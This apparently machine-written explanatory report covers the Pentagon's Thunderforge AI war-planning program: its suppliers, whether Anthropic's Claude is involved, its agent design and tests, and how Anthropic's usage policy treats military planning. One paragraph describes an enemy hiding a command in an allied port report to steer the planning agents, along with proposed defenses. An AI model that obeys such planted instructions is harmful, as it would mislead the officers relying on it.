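# Anthropic and the Thunderforge military planning program

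## What the contract announcements and press reports say about Anthropic's part

Thunderforge is a US Department of Defense project to build artificial intelligence (AI) software that helps military headquarters plan campaigns. The Pentagon announced it on 5 March 2025 and chose Scale AI, a San Francisco company, to lead it. The software runs on large language models, AI systems trained on text that can answer questions, summarize and draft documents. Nearly all the launch announcements and press reports list Microsoft as a supplier of these models, but none lists Anthropic, the company behind the language model Claude. Some other descriptions of the project do list Anthropic as a supplier, together with Meta and Microsoft, which is plausible because Anthropic has sold Claude to the US military through other deals.

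Former employees of OpenAI founded Anthropic in 2021. Its model, Claude, runs on servers operated by Anthropic or a cloud company, and customers send it text over a network rather than downloading it. Scale AI, founded in 2016, became known for preparing the data on which other companies train their models. It also sells its own software to the military, chiefly Donovan, a platform that staff officers can use to search documents and build AI agents. These agents are programs built on a language model that use tools and data to carry out a task in several steps. A chatbot might summarize a report on fuel stocks, while an agent could look up the stocks, simulate a fleet movement and write a note on whether the fuel will last.

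### The award of 5 March 2025

The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which buys commercial technology for the military, hired Scale. *The Business of Military AI*, a report for the Brennan Center for Justice (Toh and Ayoub, 2026), describes the DIU as the Pentagon's bridge to Silicon Valley. Thunderforge's first users are two combatant commands, the headquarters that plan and run US operations in a region or for a function such as cyber warfare. They are Indo-Pacific Command (INDOPACOM), which watches China, and European Command (EUCOM), which has watched Moscow for decades.

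Planning at that level is slow. Breaking Defense's *AI for war plans* reports that staff officers spend hundreds of hours gathering unit readiness reports, transport timetables, the load limits of bridges and ports, and stocks of ammunition and spare parts, much of it from computer systems that cannot exchange data. In 2024 DIU asked companies for something faster through a commercial solutions opening, a procedure in which the office publishes a problem and companies propose technology to solve it. DefenseScoop's *Combatant commands to get new generative AI tech for operational planning, wargaming* reports that the military wanted software that could digest large volumes of information, draft operation plans and orders, and wargame courses of action, the candidate plans a staff compares before the commander chooses one.

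Scale won a prototype contract, which pays a company to build and test a working version before the military decides whether to adopt it widely. GovConWire's *Meet Thunderforge* describes Scale's job as creating and testing elements of the system. If the prototype meets expectations, DIU plans to extend it to the other combatant commands. As the prime contractor, Scale holds the government contract and brings in the other suppliers, so a company such as Anthropic can supply a model to Scale without signing anything with DIU.

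Neither DIU nor Scale disclosed what the contract is worth. The only public indication is a CNBC report, republished by NBC San Diego as *Scale AI announces multimillion-dollar defense deal*, in which an anonymous source called it a multimillion-dollar deal. That could mean anything from a few million dollars to several hundred million. The description also doesn't show how Scale divides the money, so it doesn't help establish who supplies what.

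### Who supplied the language models

DIU's release credits three companies. The passage reproduced on the website AI for Less Suffering lists Scale's agent applications and testing expertise, Lattice software from the weapons maker Anduril, and language models "enabled by Microsoft". Scale AI's *Introducing Thunderforge* (2025) is a little more definite about Microsoft's role, stating that the company "is providing state of the art LLM [large language model] technology".

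DIU's phrase "enabled by Microsoft" could refer to Microsoft's own models or to models from other companies that it sells access to through its cloud service, of which OpenAI's were the best known in early 2025. The announcements therefore identify Microsoft as the company that delivers the models, but not who trained them. Claude was probably not one of them at the start. *Claude models go live on Microsoft Foundry via Azure* (Tarre, 2026) reported that Claude became generally available on Microsoft's own cloud only on 1 July 2026, almost sixteen months after the award.

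Scale's announcement also said that Anduril was integrating "Scale AI's LLM capability" into Lattice, which suggests that Scale was contributing a model as well as agents. Breaking Defense read it the same way and reported that the toolkit would use models from both Microsoft and Scale. It added that the team included other "as-yet undisclosed" subcontractors. Scale likewise described a larger team of partners "including" Anduril and Microsoft. The unnamed partners could include a model supplier, and nothing else in the launch coverage allows for one.

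The Washington Post gave a different list of suppliers, reporting that Scale was using AI tools from Microsoft and Google. Stars and Stripes carried the same report. The reporter did not attribute the detail about Google, but it may well have come from Dan Tadross, then Scale's head of federal delivery, whom the reporter had interviewed. No other launch report mentions Google as a supplier, but that is not enough reason to discard the detail, since the Post was one of the few outlets to interview someone inside Scale. If the detail is right, the official announcements left out at least one company whose technology Scale was using.

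Defense One's *Pentagon to build AI for war planning in Europe and Asia* followed the official account, naming Anduril for its sensor software and Microsoft for language models. CNBC named the same two companies. Its article mentioned Anthropic later, in a passage on the AI industry's turn towards defense work, but only for a separate November 2024 partnership with the data company Palantir and Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. A hurried reader of that article could think Anthropic was part of Thunderforge.

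Later accounts described the design in more detail but named no new supplier. An article in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, quoted at length in beSpacific's *Thunderforge Brings AI Agents to Wargames*, again gave Microsoft as the source of the language models. But it also reported Scale's description of a system of several agents, each drawing on "a range of models". That description is hard to reconcile with a single supplier, unless all of the models came through Microsoft. It fits better with a design in which Scale picks a model for each job and can replace it later.

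Later reports repeated the same short list of companies. In May 2025 Defense One (2025) described Scale, Anduril and Microsoft as the companies hired to build the system. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), an academic paper from that October on language models in military decisions, listed the same three, as did The Washington Times in December when it introduced an interview with two Scale executives. By autumn 2026 Scale was advertising results from the project at both commands. The company named no model supplier on the sign-up page for its e-book, Scale AI's *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*. These later mentions are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because most of them probably repeat the two announcements of 5 March without checking them.

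No known first-hand source supports the list of Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft. DIU and Scale published no such list, and no reporter is on record as having gotten it from a contract or an official. The most likely explanation is that somebody merged two stories. Meta and Anthropic both opened their models to US defense customers in late 2024, and articles from that period mentioned them together. For example, *Big AI Pursues Military Contracts*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, covers Anthropic's defense offering and lists Microsoft and Scale among Meta's defense partners. But it is about defense deals in general, not Thunderforge.

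There is more evidence for Meta's place on the list than for Anthropic's. Scale's language models for defense customers are adaptations of Llama 3, a model that Meta lets others download and modify. Scale AI's *Fine-Tuned LLMs for Defense* presents planning military operations as one of their main uses. If Scale contributed one of these models to Thunderforge, the system included Meta's technology from the start, whether or not anyone thought of Meta as a partner. Something similar may explain the Post's reference to Google, which publishes a family of downloadable models called Gemma. Anthropic offers no downloadable version of Claude, so its technology could not have entered the system this way.

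In June 2025, three months after the award, Meta became Scale's largest shareholder by buying a 49% non-voting stake for more than $14 billion, and Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to work for Meta. The purchase gave Meta a financial interest in Scale's contracts, including Thunderforge. It does not show that Meta supplies models to the project, though it may have encouraged writers to name Meta as a supplier. It may also have given Scale a reason to prefer Llama to a competitor's model, but no public record shows whether Scale's choices changed.

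Neither Anthropic nor Scale appears to have publicly confirmed or denied that Claude runs in Thunderforge. Their silence is weak evidence against a formal role for Anthropic. Anthropic announced its partnership with Palantir and later its own Pentagon agreement, so a formal role in what Scale called the Pentagon's flagship planning program would have been natural to announce too. A smaller role, in which Scale used Claude through an existing service, would have given neither company much reason to issue a statement.

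### How Claude could have reached the system

Anthropic and Scale have done business since well before Thunderforge. Anthropic's *Partnering with Scale to bring generative AI to enterprises* (2023) announced that Scale's customers could use Claude, with security provided through each customer's private environment on Amazon's cloud. Scale AI's *Scale + Anthropic* (2023), published the same day, describes an offering for businesses that wanted to build applications on Claude. Neither announcement mentions military customers. The partnership shows that, two years before the award, Scale had the commercial and technical means to put Claude into a product.

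Whether it did so in its defense products is less clear. An older version of the web page for Scale AI's *Donovan* lists Anthropic among the model developers Scale works with, but its examples of models for military users came from OpenAI, Cohere and Meta. On the newer page, Scale tells customers that they can choose their own model provider, and the screenshots show Llama and Gemma. Scale has not published a full list of the models on the platform or said that Thunderforge uses the same selection.

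A cloud reseller is another possible route, and the best documented one for Claude's military use in general. Thunderforge has to handle classified information at several levels, so it can use only models that the military has cleared for its closed networks. Claude had that clearance when few others did. Fortune (2026) traced it to the 2024 deal with Palantir and AWS, which ran the secure software and the cloud servers that hosted the model. AWS also markets Claude directly to government agencies. Scale could have bought access through one of these channels. But neither Palantir nor Amazon appears in any published account of the Thunderforge team, and Scale would have needed a reason to go outside the team when Microsoft was already on it to provide models.

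The remaining possibility is a direct licence between Anthropic and Scale for Thunderforge, but none has surfaced. Such a licence would be separate from Anthropic's own agreement with the Pentagon, a two-year prototype deal with a ceiling of $200 million. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office signed that agreement in July 2025, four months after a different office made the Thunderforge award. The Intercept sued for records of the agreement and of parallel ones with Google, OpenAI and xAI, and obtained more than 400 pages, many of them heavily redacted. Its article *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) does not link Anthropic's agreement to Thunderforge, and Anthropic did not answer the outlet's questions.

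These channels all exist, but Claude is not known to have entered Thunderforge through any of them. A command can also use Claude every day for other work while Thunderforge runs on other models, so evidence that a command uses Claude does not show that Thunderforge does. A month before the award, Admiral Samuel Paparo, the head of INDOPACOM, told a conference that his command was already using a large language model. Defense One, which reported the remark, did not identify the model.

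### How much weight the announcements can bear

DIU and Scale both had first-hand knowledge, and both named Microsoft in their announcements, so Microsoft's role at the launch is about as certain as anything in this account. The announcements are much weaker evidence about companies they leave out. They are partly advertising, so they name partners who agreed to be mentioned and whose names help with publicity. They also describe the program only at launch, and a prime contractor with interchangeable models can switch suppliers in the second year without telling the public.

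Other records might fill the gap, but outsiders can rarely see them. Toh and Ayoub found that the military keeps its inventories of AI systems secret and that Congress, too, often lacks basic information about what the Pentagon is adopting. They even question whether the Pentagon can always get the data it needs to monitor systems owned by private companies. Scale's subcontracts and the list of models approved to run in Thunderforge at each command would settle the matter, but neither is public.

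## What exercises and tests show about the planning system

Thunderforge is meant to speed up a planning process that US headquarters still run mostly by hand. The Joint Planning Process has seven steps and can take up to two years for an operation covering a whole region, according to Scale AI's white paper *The Agentic Revolution in War* (2026). By then parts of the plan are out of date. Scale gives the example of small first-person-view drones, which spread through the war in Ukraine faster than planners could account for them. In a crisis the staff has far less time, and the enemy's first move can make much of a standing plan irrelevant.

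### What DIU asked for

DIU published its requirements on 23 August 2024 and gave companies two weeks to respond. DefenseScoop's *DIU wants to buy generative AI tech for Thunderforge initiative* reports that, besides summaries, draft plans and wargames, DIU wanted software that could find patterns across material in many formats and compare the advantages and risks of each course of action.

MeriTalk adds that the system had to work on damaged or unreliable networks and support sensitivity analysis, which means changing an assumption to see whether the preferred option is still the best. Stars and Stripes also lists intelligence summaries and audit trails, which are records that let an officer trace the AI's recommendations back to the material behind them.

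DIU warned in its request, quoted by CDO Magazine (2024), that bringing generative AI into joint planning "presents challenges". It required that staff be able to review, change and compare the software's output. It also preferred companies whose products already ran on classified networks.

### How the system would handle one planning task

An invented scenario shows how the parts work together, using functions drawn from DIU, Scale and press reports. In the scenario, a typhoon closes the main port of an allied island in the western Pacific. INDOPACOM must still land 4,000 soldiers and two air-defense batteries there within twelve days, while a hostile navy holds exercises nearby.

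A planner types a request in ordinary English. Agents search the command's databases for ship positions, unit readiness, fuel stocks and the condition of a smaller second port. A language model summarizes the written reports, ideally noting that two surveys give different weight limits for the second port's pier. The staff then carry out mission analysis, in which they settle what the operation has to achieve, with which forces and under what limits and assumptions. One assumption might be that the hostile navy will watch the operation without firing.

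Next the system helps draft courses of action. One option sends everything by sea to the second port, and another flies the soldiers in and ships only the heavy equipment. The IEEE Spectrum article excerpted by beSpacific describes several agents that critique a plan in parallel, each from the viewpoint of a different military domain, and flag weaknesses that human planners have missed. A logistics agent might report that the pier can't carry the missile launchers, and a cyber agent might report that the airlift depends on one vulnerable scheduling network.

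The options then go into simulated wargames. Scale AI describes three layers: an interface where planners ask questions in ordinary language, agents that run simulators and collect the results, and the simulators themselves. Specialists now have to load the data, run the models and interpret the results. That can take days, and Scale says rigorous modeling is often the first thing staffs drop in a crisis. With agents, planners could start the simulations themselves.

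One of the first simulators chosen for Thunderforge is SAFE-SiM, from the Pentagon's research agency DARPA. It models operations from the seafloor to space, including cyber and electronic warfare, faster than real time. Thunderforge also uses Anduril's Lattice, which includes modeling and simulation tools, according to Scale AI's launch post. Public accounts don't explain how the work is divided between Lattice and SAFE-SiM.

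In the example, the sea option might succeed in most runs but fail whenever the second port loses power. An agent could start another round with different assumptions about the power supply, write up the findings and compare the options. Scale expects this process to take hours or days instead of weeks or months.

The commander then picks an option, a language model drafts the order, and officers correct it before anyone acts on it. DIU had asked for help with both planning paperwork and developing courses of action. Scale says Thunderforge focuses on harder steps such as developing courses of action, not on the paperwork, which it says language models already handle with ease. The draft order could therefore come from a separate tool running on a different language model.

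Some of this design was still a plan in early 2026. Tadross and Jonker (2026), who both work at Scale, write in *Securing America's Decision Advantage* that agents "will be designed" to do the large overnight simulation runs. The white paper, published the same month, also describes plans that update themselves from live sensor data, but labels this "not yet a capability".

### From "in the loop" to "on the loop"

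Scale's launch post promised that the agents would work "always under human oversight", which can mean very different amounts of involvement. A human in the loop checks or approves each step. A human on the loop sets the goal, leaves the intermediate steps to the agents and intervenes at chosen points. Dan Tadross, by then Scale's head of public sector, told IEEE Spectrum that Thunderforge moves the operator from "micromanaging a single process" to judging the options the agents generate. Tadross and Jonker call manual review of every piece of data a "fatal bottleneck" and say that removing it makes the commander a strategist without giving up human control.

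In the typhoon example, an officer in the loop would read both surveys of the pier and decide which to believe, while an officer on the loop might see three ranked options all based on the survey an agent selected. The commander makes the final choice either way, but rejecting a bad option is easier than noticing that a better one is missing. The commander's control therefore depends on how much of the underlying work the staff can inspect and whether they have time to do so.

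For weapons, "on the loop" usually means that a human supervises a system that can fire without human approval. Scale also covers that case in its white paper and expects some systems to operate with full autonomy when jamming cuts off their communications. That passage is about military agents in general, not Thunderforge. Scale expects humans to keep deciding directly on individual targets, urban operations and strategic moves that could escalate a conflict, even if this is somewhat slower.

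In 2025, Tadross said Thunderforge was meant to help commanders plan and strategize, not to support front-line soldiers deciding whether to use weapons, according to Stars and Stripes. His statement identifies the users but does not limit what the plans contain. A campaign plan can assign forces to strike targets, so whether planning counts as weapons use depends on how a model supplier words its rules.

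### Pacific Sentry and the 36% figure

The first known trial took place in Pacific Sentry, an annual exercise in which INDOPACOM's headquarters and subordinate commands face a simulated enemy. Defense One's *INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise* (2025) quotes Bob Stephenson, the command's director of requirements and resources, at a conference run by Scale in June 2025. He said the command had finished one exercise and the next phase would combine existing AI applications, "the reasoning models", with Thunderforge's agents, simulations and assessment of courses of action.

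Stephenson was speaking before that phase began, so he had no results to report. IEEE Spectrum later confirmed that INDOPACOM had tested some of Thunderforge's capabilities in a tabletop exercise that June. No assessment of the exercise appears to be public. The exercise shows that a headquarters could try parts of the software about three months after the award, but not that the software improved the headquarters' plans. In January 2026 Scale described testing as "underway" at both commands but gave no results.

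In autumn 2026, planning teams were reported to have finished mission analysis 36% faster than control groups, with output of equal or higher quality, in independent testing by "a leading defense research organization". The source is *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary on the site Newsroom America of a Breaking Defense item about Scale's new e-book. In its public advertising for the e-book, Scale does not identify the testing organization, the number of teams or the measure of quality. It also does not say whether the teams used Thunderforge or another set of Scale's agents.

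On its sponsored sign-up page, Scale AI promises to "compress strategic and operational planning time by 36%", but the reported test covered only mission analysis, one step of the process. If that step took a fifth of the total time and nothing else changed, the whole plan would be ready about 7% sooner. The 36% figure is also ambiguous, because it could mean a 36% cut in time or a 36% higher rate of work. A ten-hour job would take 6.4 hours in the first case and about 7.4 in the second.

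A gain of this size is still believable, since mission analysis involves a lot of reading and summarizing, which language models do well. Comparison with control groups is also the right kind of test, and Scale's white paper had recommended a similar comparison between planning staffs with and without agents. Outsiders can't judge the claim about quality. Graders who reward complete and well-written documents could favor the AI-assisted teams even if those teams' plans rested on worse assumptions. The result is also little evidence of how well simulated wargaming works, which is the part of Thunderforge that Scale presents as its main advance.

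The Air Force has disclosed more about DASH 2, a comparable experiment with a different system. Air University reports that it compared people working alone with people working alongside machines, and measured speed, quantity and quality. Officials with no product to sell have also been more cautious than Scale. *Where AI is — and isn’t — accelerating military missions today* (Mitchell, 2026) quotes Paul Damchik, a senior technical adviser in Army intelligence, as saying that automated intelligence analysis "doesn't exist today", although AI helps with research and searching data. Damchik was not discussing Thunderforge, and his view is compatible with a real 36% gain, because software can make analysts faster without being able to replace them.

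None of the published accounts of these trials identifies the language model involved. Stephenson did not name the reasoning models used in Pacific Sentry, and he described them as separate from Thunderforge. Scale recommends in its white paper mixing models from several developers, so a result from one trial may not apply to the combination in use a year later.

### Incoherent plans and undue trust

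Language models sometimes state false things with confidence. Bryce Goodman, who leads the program at DIU, gave IEEE Spectrum the example of a plan that looks convincing until closer inspection shows it sends a warship straight through Australia.

Scale addresses this by surrounding the language model with other checks, including constraints on the agents, verification and repeated testing. A simulator with an accurate coastline should catch the error with Goodman's warship, and a naval agent might flag it even earlier. These checks work best on physical errors and are much weaker against bad assumptions. If the staff in the typhoon example are wrong to think that the hostile navy will only watch, every simulation built on that belief will be wrong too. An agent could also misstate the plan when it converts the text into settings for the simulator, and the officers would then be reading a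 plan that nobody had tested. Agents built on the same language model may also miss the same errors, which supports Scale's preference for mixing models.

People also tend to accept a machine's answer without checking it enough, a habit known as automation bias. Scale AI concedes that language models' output "can be persuasive" but is often impossible to audit, and that a convincing explanation can hide an error. It therefore wants evaluators to test what the agents do rather than rely on the reasons they give. The same caution applies to DIU's audit trails. An officer can check a list of the reports and simulation runs behind a recommendation, but an explanation written by the model may only make a bad plan more persuasive.

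An enemy could exploit this trust. Language models do not reliably separate information from instructions, so a hostile agency could hide a command in a port report from an allied government and steer the agents away from the best option. Scale warns that officers under time pressure might approve the result. It proposes recording where important data came from, giving each agent as little access as possible, testing the system with simulated attacks throughout its life, and making sure headquarters can still work when the system is unreliable.

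Scale also proposes finding out where a system fails and telling its users. The white paper cites a 2020 Pentagon trial of software that watched security cameras for intruders. The software matched or beat human guards in bright daylight and full darkness but did much worse at dawn and dusk. The resulting instructions suggested halving the number of guards when the software performed well, and using the maximum number, or even switching the software off, when it performed poorly.

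Testers could count the intruders that the camera software missed, but war plans are harder to test because no one can fight the same war several times to see which plan works best. Simulations are the obvious substitute, but they have the weakness with assumptions described above. Scale says it tests the data, the underlying models, the interactions between agents and the human monitoring, and that it must complete the Pentagon's responsible-AI worksheets before release. It also acknowledges that standard measures of AI reliability "remain immature". No public document identifies which planning tasks Thunderforge handles badly.

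Whether staff catch the agents' mistakes depends in part on how headquarters use the time they save. Breaking Defense reported that the Pentagon wants AI to give staff more time to think, and they could use some of that time to check the agents' work. Scale puts more weight on deciding before the enemy does, and calls speed of decision a weapons system. If a staff uses all of the saved time to move faster, it will have no more time than before to catch a mistake like Goodman's, and it will have more machine-written material to check.

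## Anthropic's usage policy and whether it allows war planning

Anthropic's usage policy is a public list of prohibited uses of Claude, plus extra conditions for sensitive work such as medical advice. If Claude ran in Thunderforge, the policy applied to the officers who used it, unless Anthropic had agreed to other terms. The policy has no rule specifically about military planning. Whether it allows such planning depends mainly on its ban on weapons work and on the phrase "battlefield management" in its ban on tracking people.

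### How the rules changed

Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*, counts five versions of Anthropic's usage policy, with effective dates from September 2023 to November 2026. The earliest, Anthropic's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023), came closest to a plain ban on planning attacks and made no exception for governments. Customers could not use Claude to design, market, help distribute or "utilize" weapons. Businesses also could not use it for battlefield management, which Anthropic listed alongside facial recognition and predictive policing.

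Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024), which took effect on 6 June 2024, dropped the word "utilize" from its weapons clause. The clause now covered anyone who would "produce, modify, design, market, or distribute" weapons. Manufacturers and dealers do these things, but a headquarters planning to fire missiles it already owns does none of them. Anthropic also added a paragraph that lets it agree on different limits with "certain governmental customers" if it judges the contract's limits and safeguards adequate.

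Anthropic may not have meant to allow weapons use. Later that month, it wrote in *Expanding access to Claude for government* that its restrictions on "the design or use of weapons" remained in place. It may have thought another rule covered use, since the policy also forbids facilitating violence against people or property, or it may have described the weapons clause loosely.

The usage policy in force when the Pentagon announced Thunderforge in March 2025 dates from 26 June 2024. *Anthropic has new rules for a more dangerous AI landscape*, an August 2025 article on the policy that replaced it, quotes the old weapons clause, which has the same wording as in the 6 June text. The 6 June text and the current policy both ban battlefield management, so the policy in force in March 2025 almost certainly did too.

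The replacement took effect on 15 September 2025. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) explained changes on hacking, AI agents, politics and law enforcement, but it did not mention the change to the weapons clause. The company had added a list of especially dangerous weapons that nobody may develop with Claude. Because the list concerned developing weapons, it hardly affected military planning staff.

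Anthropic's current *Usage Policy*, in force since 12 November 2026, prohibits users from developing or operating software for weapons, "including targeting, fire control, or engagement", and from putting weapons on drones. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic修订使用政策，首次禁止用户虐待Claude AI模型* (2026), relayed a report by The Verge that Anthropic had found several attempts to use Claude to build weapon guidance or control software.

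*2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes most of Anthropic's changes as clarifications of existing rules. The top of the post separately lists two additions: controls on physical actions that Claude takes on its own, and a rule on abusive behavior toward Anthropic's models. It also mentions weapons development, but as one of the patterns of misuse behind the update, so the line on targeting is probably meant as a clarification. If so, Anthropic believes it already banned targeting software in March 2025, although the clause in force then did not mention targeting.

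### Rules for someone who reaches Claude through a contractor

Anthropic's usage policy would apply to a planner at INDOPACOM who used Claude through Thunderforge, even though the planner would have no contract with Anthropic. The 2024 version covered anyone who used Anthropic's products, and the 2025 version, as Rijo quotes it, extended to people with access through "authorized resellers or passthrough access". The current version adds the end users of any product that includes Claude. It also makes whoever builds or deploys an agent responsible for what the agent does.

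In practice Anthropic could act only against its own customer, either Scale or a cloud company that sold Claude to Scale. It could limit or end that customer's access, and the headquarters would then lose the model too. Before November 2026 Anthropic reserved this step for violations it had learned of, but now a suspicion is enough. Anthropic still relies on monitoring by its safeguards staff to notice violations, and the policy doesn't explain how that works on a classified network, where those staff may be unable to read what officers type.

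It is harder to tell whether an exception applies when the military gets Anthropic's models through a contractor, because the policy reserves exceptions for government customers and Scale is a private company. Terms that Anthropic agreed with one Pentagon office would not necessarily apply to a product that Scale sells to another. Anthropic could write similar terms into its contract with a contractor, but the public policy does not specify whether it does.

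Anthropic has described in any detail only the exceptions from June 2024. These let "carefully selected government agencies" use Claude for lawful foreign intelligence analysis, such as finding human traffickers, exposing covert influence campaigns, and warning of military activities early enough for diplomats to act. Anthropic limited the exceptions to models at AI Safety Level 2, a lower level on its own scale of how dangerous a model could be. Elsewhere, it has called foreign intelligence analysis an example of what it may allow, so it could allow other uses too.

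No public source lists the agencies, gives the wording of the contracts or records any later exceptions. Customers may not be free to disclose these details, because an older copy of Anthropic's commercial terms bars both sides from making public statements about a customer's use of Claude without the other's permission. If a similar term applies to Thunderforge, the two companies' silence is even weaker evidence about whether the program uses Claude.

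### Anthropic's defense agreements and its reasons

Anthropic's first large step into defense was its November 2024 deal with Palantir and Amazon, which put Claude on a Palantir platform cleared for information up to the "secret" level. Scientific American's *How Anthropic's safety-first ethos collided with the Pentagon* describes Claude as the first large language model known to operate inside classified systems. Anthropic went further in July 2025 with a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. Toh and Ayoub report that the Pentagon asked Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI to build prototype agents for "a variety of mission areas". That phrase is broad enough to include campaign planning, though it doesn't mention it explicitly.

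During its 2026 dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic named operational planning as one of the things defense and intelligence agencies were doing with Claude. AI Spectrum India's *Anthropic reaffirms US defence commitment after cutting off China linked access* also lists intelligence analysis, cyber operations, and modelling and simulation. The list goes well beyond the June 2024 exceptions to Anthropic's usage policy. By then, Anthropic was refusing only two uses, mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. So it accepts operational planning by defense customers, either because it thinks the public policy never forbade such work or because its contracts waive the rules that did. Public information doesn't show which explanation is correct.

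Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defends this work in general terms, saying the company will support national defense in every way "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". On that view, democracies need strong AI for their defense, but a supplier should refuse uses that would damage democracy. In 2024 Anthropic made the milder claim that AI could help elected governments promote peace and security. The company also presents its caution as a selling point. *Federal government departments and agencies can now purchase Claude* credits strict usage policies, among other things, with making Claude suitable for national security work.

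Money is also a reason. *The new 'land grab' for AI companies* (Hays, 2024) reported that AI companies were under pressure to earn back enormous development costs, and that defense contracts can pay for years. Amazon, Anthropic's largest backer at the time, was perhaps the Pentagon's largest cloud supplier and stood to gain from offering Claude to the Pentagon.

Amodei judges a use of AI by what it would do to a democracy. By that standard, it is acceptable, even welcome, for an American headquarters to plan a campaign against an autocracy. Anthropic's usage policy instead classifies uses by activity and has no general allowance for lawful military force. An attack plan can therefore pass Amodei's test and still break the public rules, in which case only a negotiated exception would permit it.

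### Four planning tasks against the text

The verdicts below are based on the policy's wording. Neither Anthropic nor a court has ruled on these cases, and a private exception could change any of them.

| Task | Rules in force in March 2025 | Rules since November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Summarizing intelligence | Allowed for ships and units; tracking a person needs an exception | The same, with a wider ban on tracking |
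| Allocating ships and fuel | Allowed, unless it counts as battlefield management | The same |
| Comparing strike plans | Unclear, but probably forbidden | Forbidden once a plan matches weapons to targets |
| Drafting an order | Allowed for movements; unclear for attacks | Allowed for movements; forbidden if the order feeds a weapon's software |

**Summarizing intelligence.** A summary of where a hostile fleet is exercising involves no weapon and tracks no individual, but a summary of an enemy admiral's phone calls falls under the policy's ban on tracking a person's communications without consent. The current version also covers a person's property and the analysis of data collected earlier, so the ban now applies even if another agency intercepted the calls. The 2024 exceptions fit intelligence summaries better than any other task, but it is unknown whether Anthropic ever granted one to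 the intelligence staff of INDOPACOM or EUCOM.

The only term in the policy that could forbid allocating ships and fuel is "battlefield management", which Anthropic has never defined there. Soldiers use similar terms for directing forces during a fight. The policy lists it as an example of tracking people, which suggests a narrow meaning that would not cover working out in advance how much fuel a convoy needs. It would be much harder to argue that the policy allows a system that uses live sensor data to move ships during the fighting.

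In March 2025, the weapons clause in Anthropic's usage policy dealt with making and trading weapons, so it did not clearly cover comparing two strike plans. Other rules did, because they barred users from facilitating violence against groups or property, helping to destroy power grids and other critical infrastructure, or interfering with military bases. Read literally, these rules forbade planning an attack on an enemy airfield. Their headings suggest that Anthropic was thinking of extremists and saboteurs, but it wrote no exemption for lawful war.

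The current text is more restrictive. Choosing which missile should hit which radar is targeting, and anyone who runs software for that purpose breaks the rule. Another line forbids planning the deployment of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, or of "explosive or improvised explosive devices". Anthropic probably had homemade bombs in mind, but an air-dropped bomb is also an explosive device. A planner could still ask broader questions, such as whether a campaign should start with a blockade or an air offensive, and argue that this is strategy and not targeting, though that argument gets weaker as the plan becomes more detailed.

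Whether Claude may draft a military order depends on the order's content. Claude may write an order moving a brigade to a port. An order to attack is less clear. The commander has already made the decision and a human will receive the text, so Claude is not operating a weapon. But writing the instructions still helps carry out the attack, which is hard to reconcile with the ban on facilitating violence. If software turned the order directly into commands for an armed drone, the current weapons clause would forbid this use.

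Human review affects these conclusions less than the Pentagon's and Scale's assurances about oversight might suggest. The policy requires a qualified person to check Claude's advice in listed areas such as law, medicine, credit and housing, but the list does not include war. The universal bans apply even if an officer reviews and approves the result.

### Critics and replies

Criticism of Thunderforge has mostly been separate from criticism of Anthropic's military work. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, for example, discusses Thunderforge but does not include Anthropic among the companies involved. The people quoted below were writing or speaking about Anthropic, or about military AI in general. No known critic has argued that Anthropic broke its own policy through Thunderforge, which is not surprising given how doubtful it is that the system uses Claude.

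Peter Asaro, a co-founder of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, thinks an AI system can contribute to killing without firing a weapon. In Scientific American, he cites Israel's Lavender and Gospel systems, which reportedly produced long lists of targets for humans to approve. He grants that a human who decides on the final list provides the kind of supervision he wants to require. But the military still comes to rely on the machine to choose targets, and human approval doesn't show how carefully anyone examined each one. Toh and Ayoub also worry about automation bias, and add that showing people as points on a screen could make soldiers less sensitive to killing.

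Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology points to the "boring applications" of language models. Most staff work is paperwork, and it would be odd to treat a fuel table like a target list. A commander who compares three campaign options over several days also has more time to find mistakes than an officer approving targets one after another. Both points are fair, but neither offers much reassurance about strike plans if AI agents have already picked the targets inside each option and nobody reviews them.

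The list of uses includes operational planning, which is evidence against Scientific American's suggestion that Anthropic might be trying to keep Claude to paperwork and away from mission planning. The magazine's other worry, which is harder to answer, is that the distinction between clerical work and targeting becomes less clear as the models improve, because a team of agents that can split up and debug a large program can also map an insurgent group's supply chain.

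Outsiders can rely less on a public rule if the company can make exceptions to it in contracts they never see, and the secrecy Toh and Ayoub found around the Pentagon's AI systems leaves few other ways to check. Companies also face pressure to expand the work they first agree to. A former Pentagon official told Hays that some companies try to stay out of the "kill chain", the sequence of steps in an attack, but that "once you get in, you want to expand", and such concerns sometimes fade when the money is large enough.

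In 2024, Anthropic said that the exceptions to its usage policy were narrow and that everything else remained forbidden. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Wants to Be the One Good AI Company in Trump's America*, citing Semafor, reported that law enforcement agencies felt stifled by the policy's limits on surveillance. This is some outside evidence that those limits had force and put Anthropic at some disadvantage, but it doesn't show the same for planning, where the uses reported in 2026 went beyond the exceptions announced in 2024. The public policy still binds customers without an exception, but it is a poor guide to what customers with one may do.

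A third complaint is that companies known for caution made military AI respectable. If even a company founded over safety concerns sells to the Pentagon, an engineer elsewhere has less reason to object. Hays does not make this accusation herself, but some of her reporting supports it. She writes that Google's staff protested in 2018 against its work on a Pentagon drone program, and that by late 2024 Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, which had first built Claude to be "harmless", were all seeking defense work. Erica Brescia, an investor at Redpoint Ventures, told her that such work had recently become more socially acceptable in technology circles.

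This is plausible but hard to prove. Hays mostly reports other causes: the size of the contracts, a changed political climate, an influential essay from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, and layoffs that made employees less willing to protest. Palantir and Anduril had built their businesses on defense years earlier. Anthropic's example probably made the change easier, but the other companies had enough reason to make it anyway.

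## What the 2026 dispute revealed about Claude in military planning

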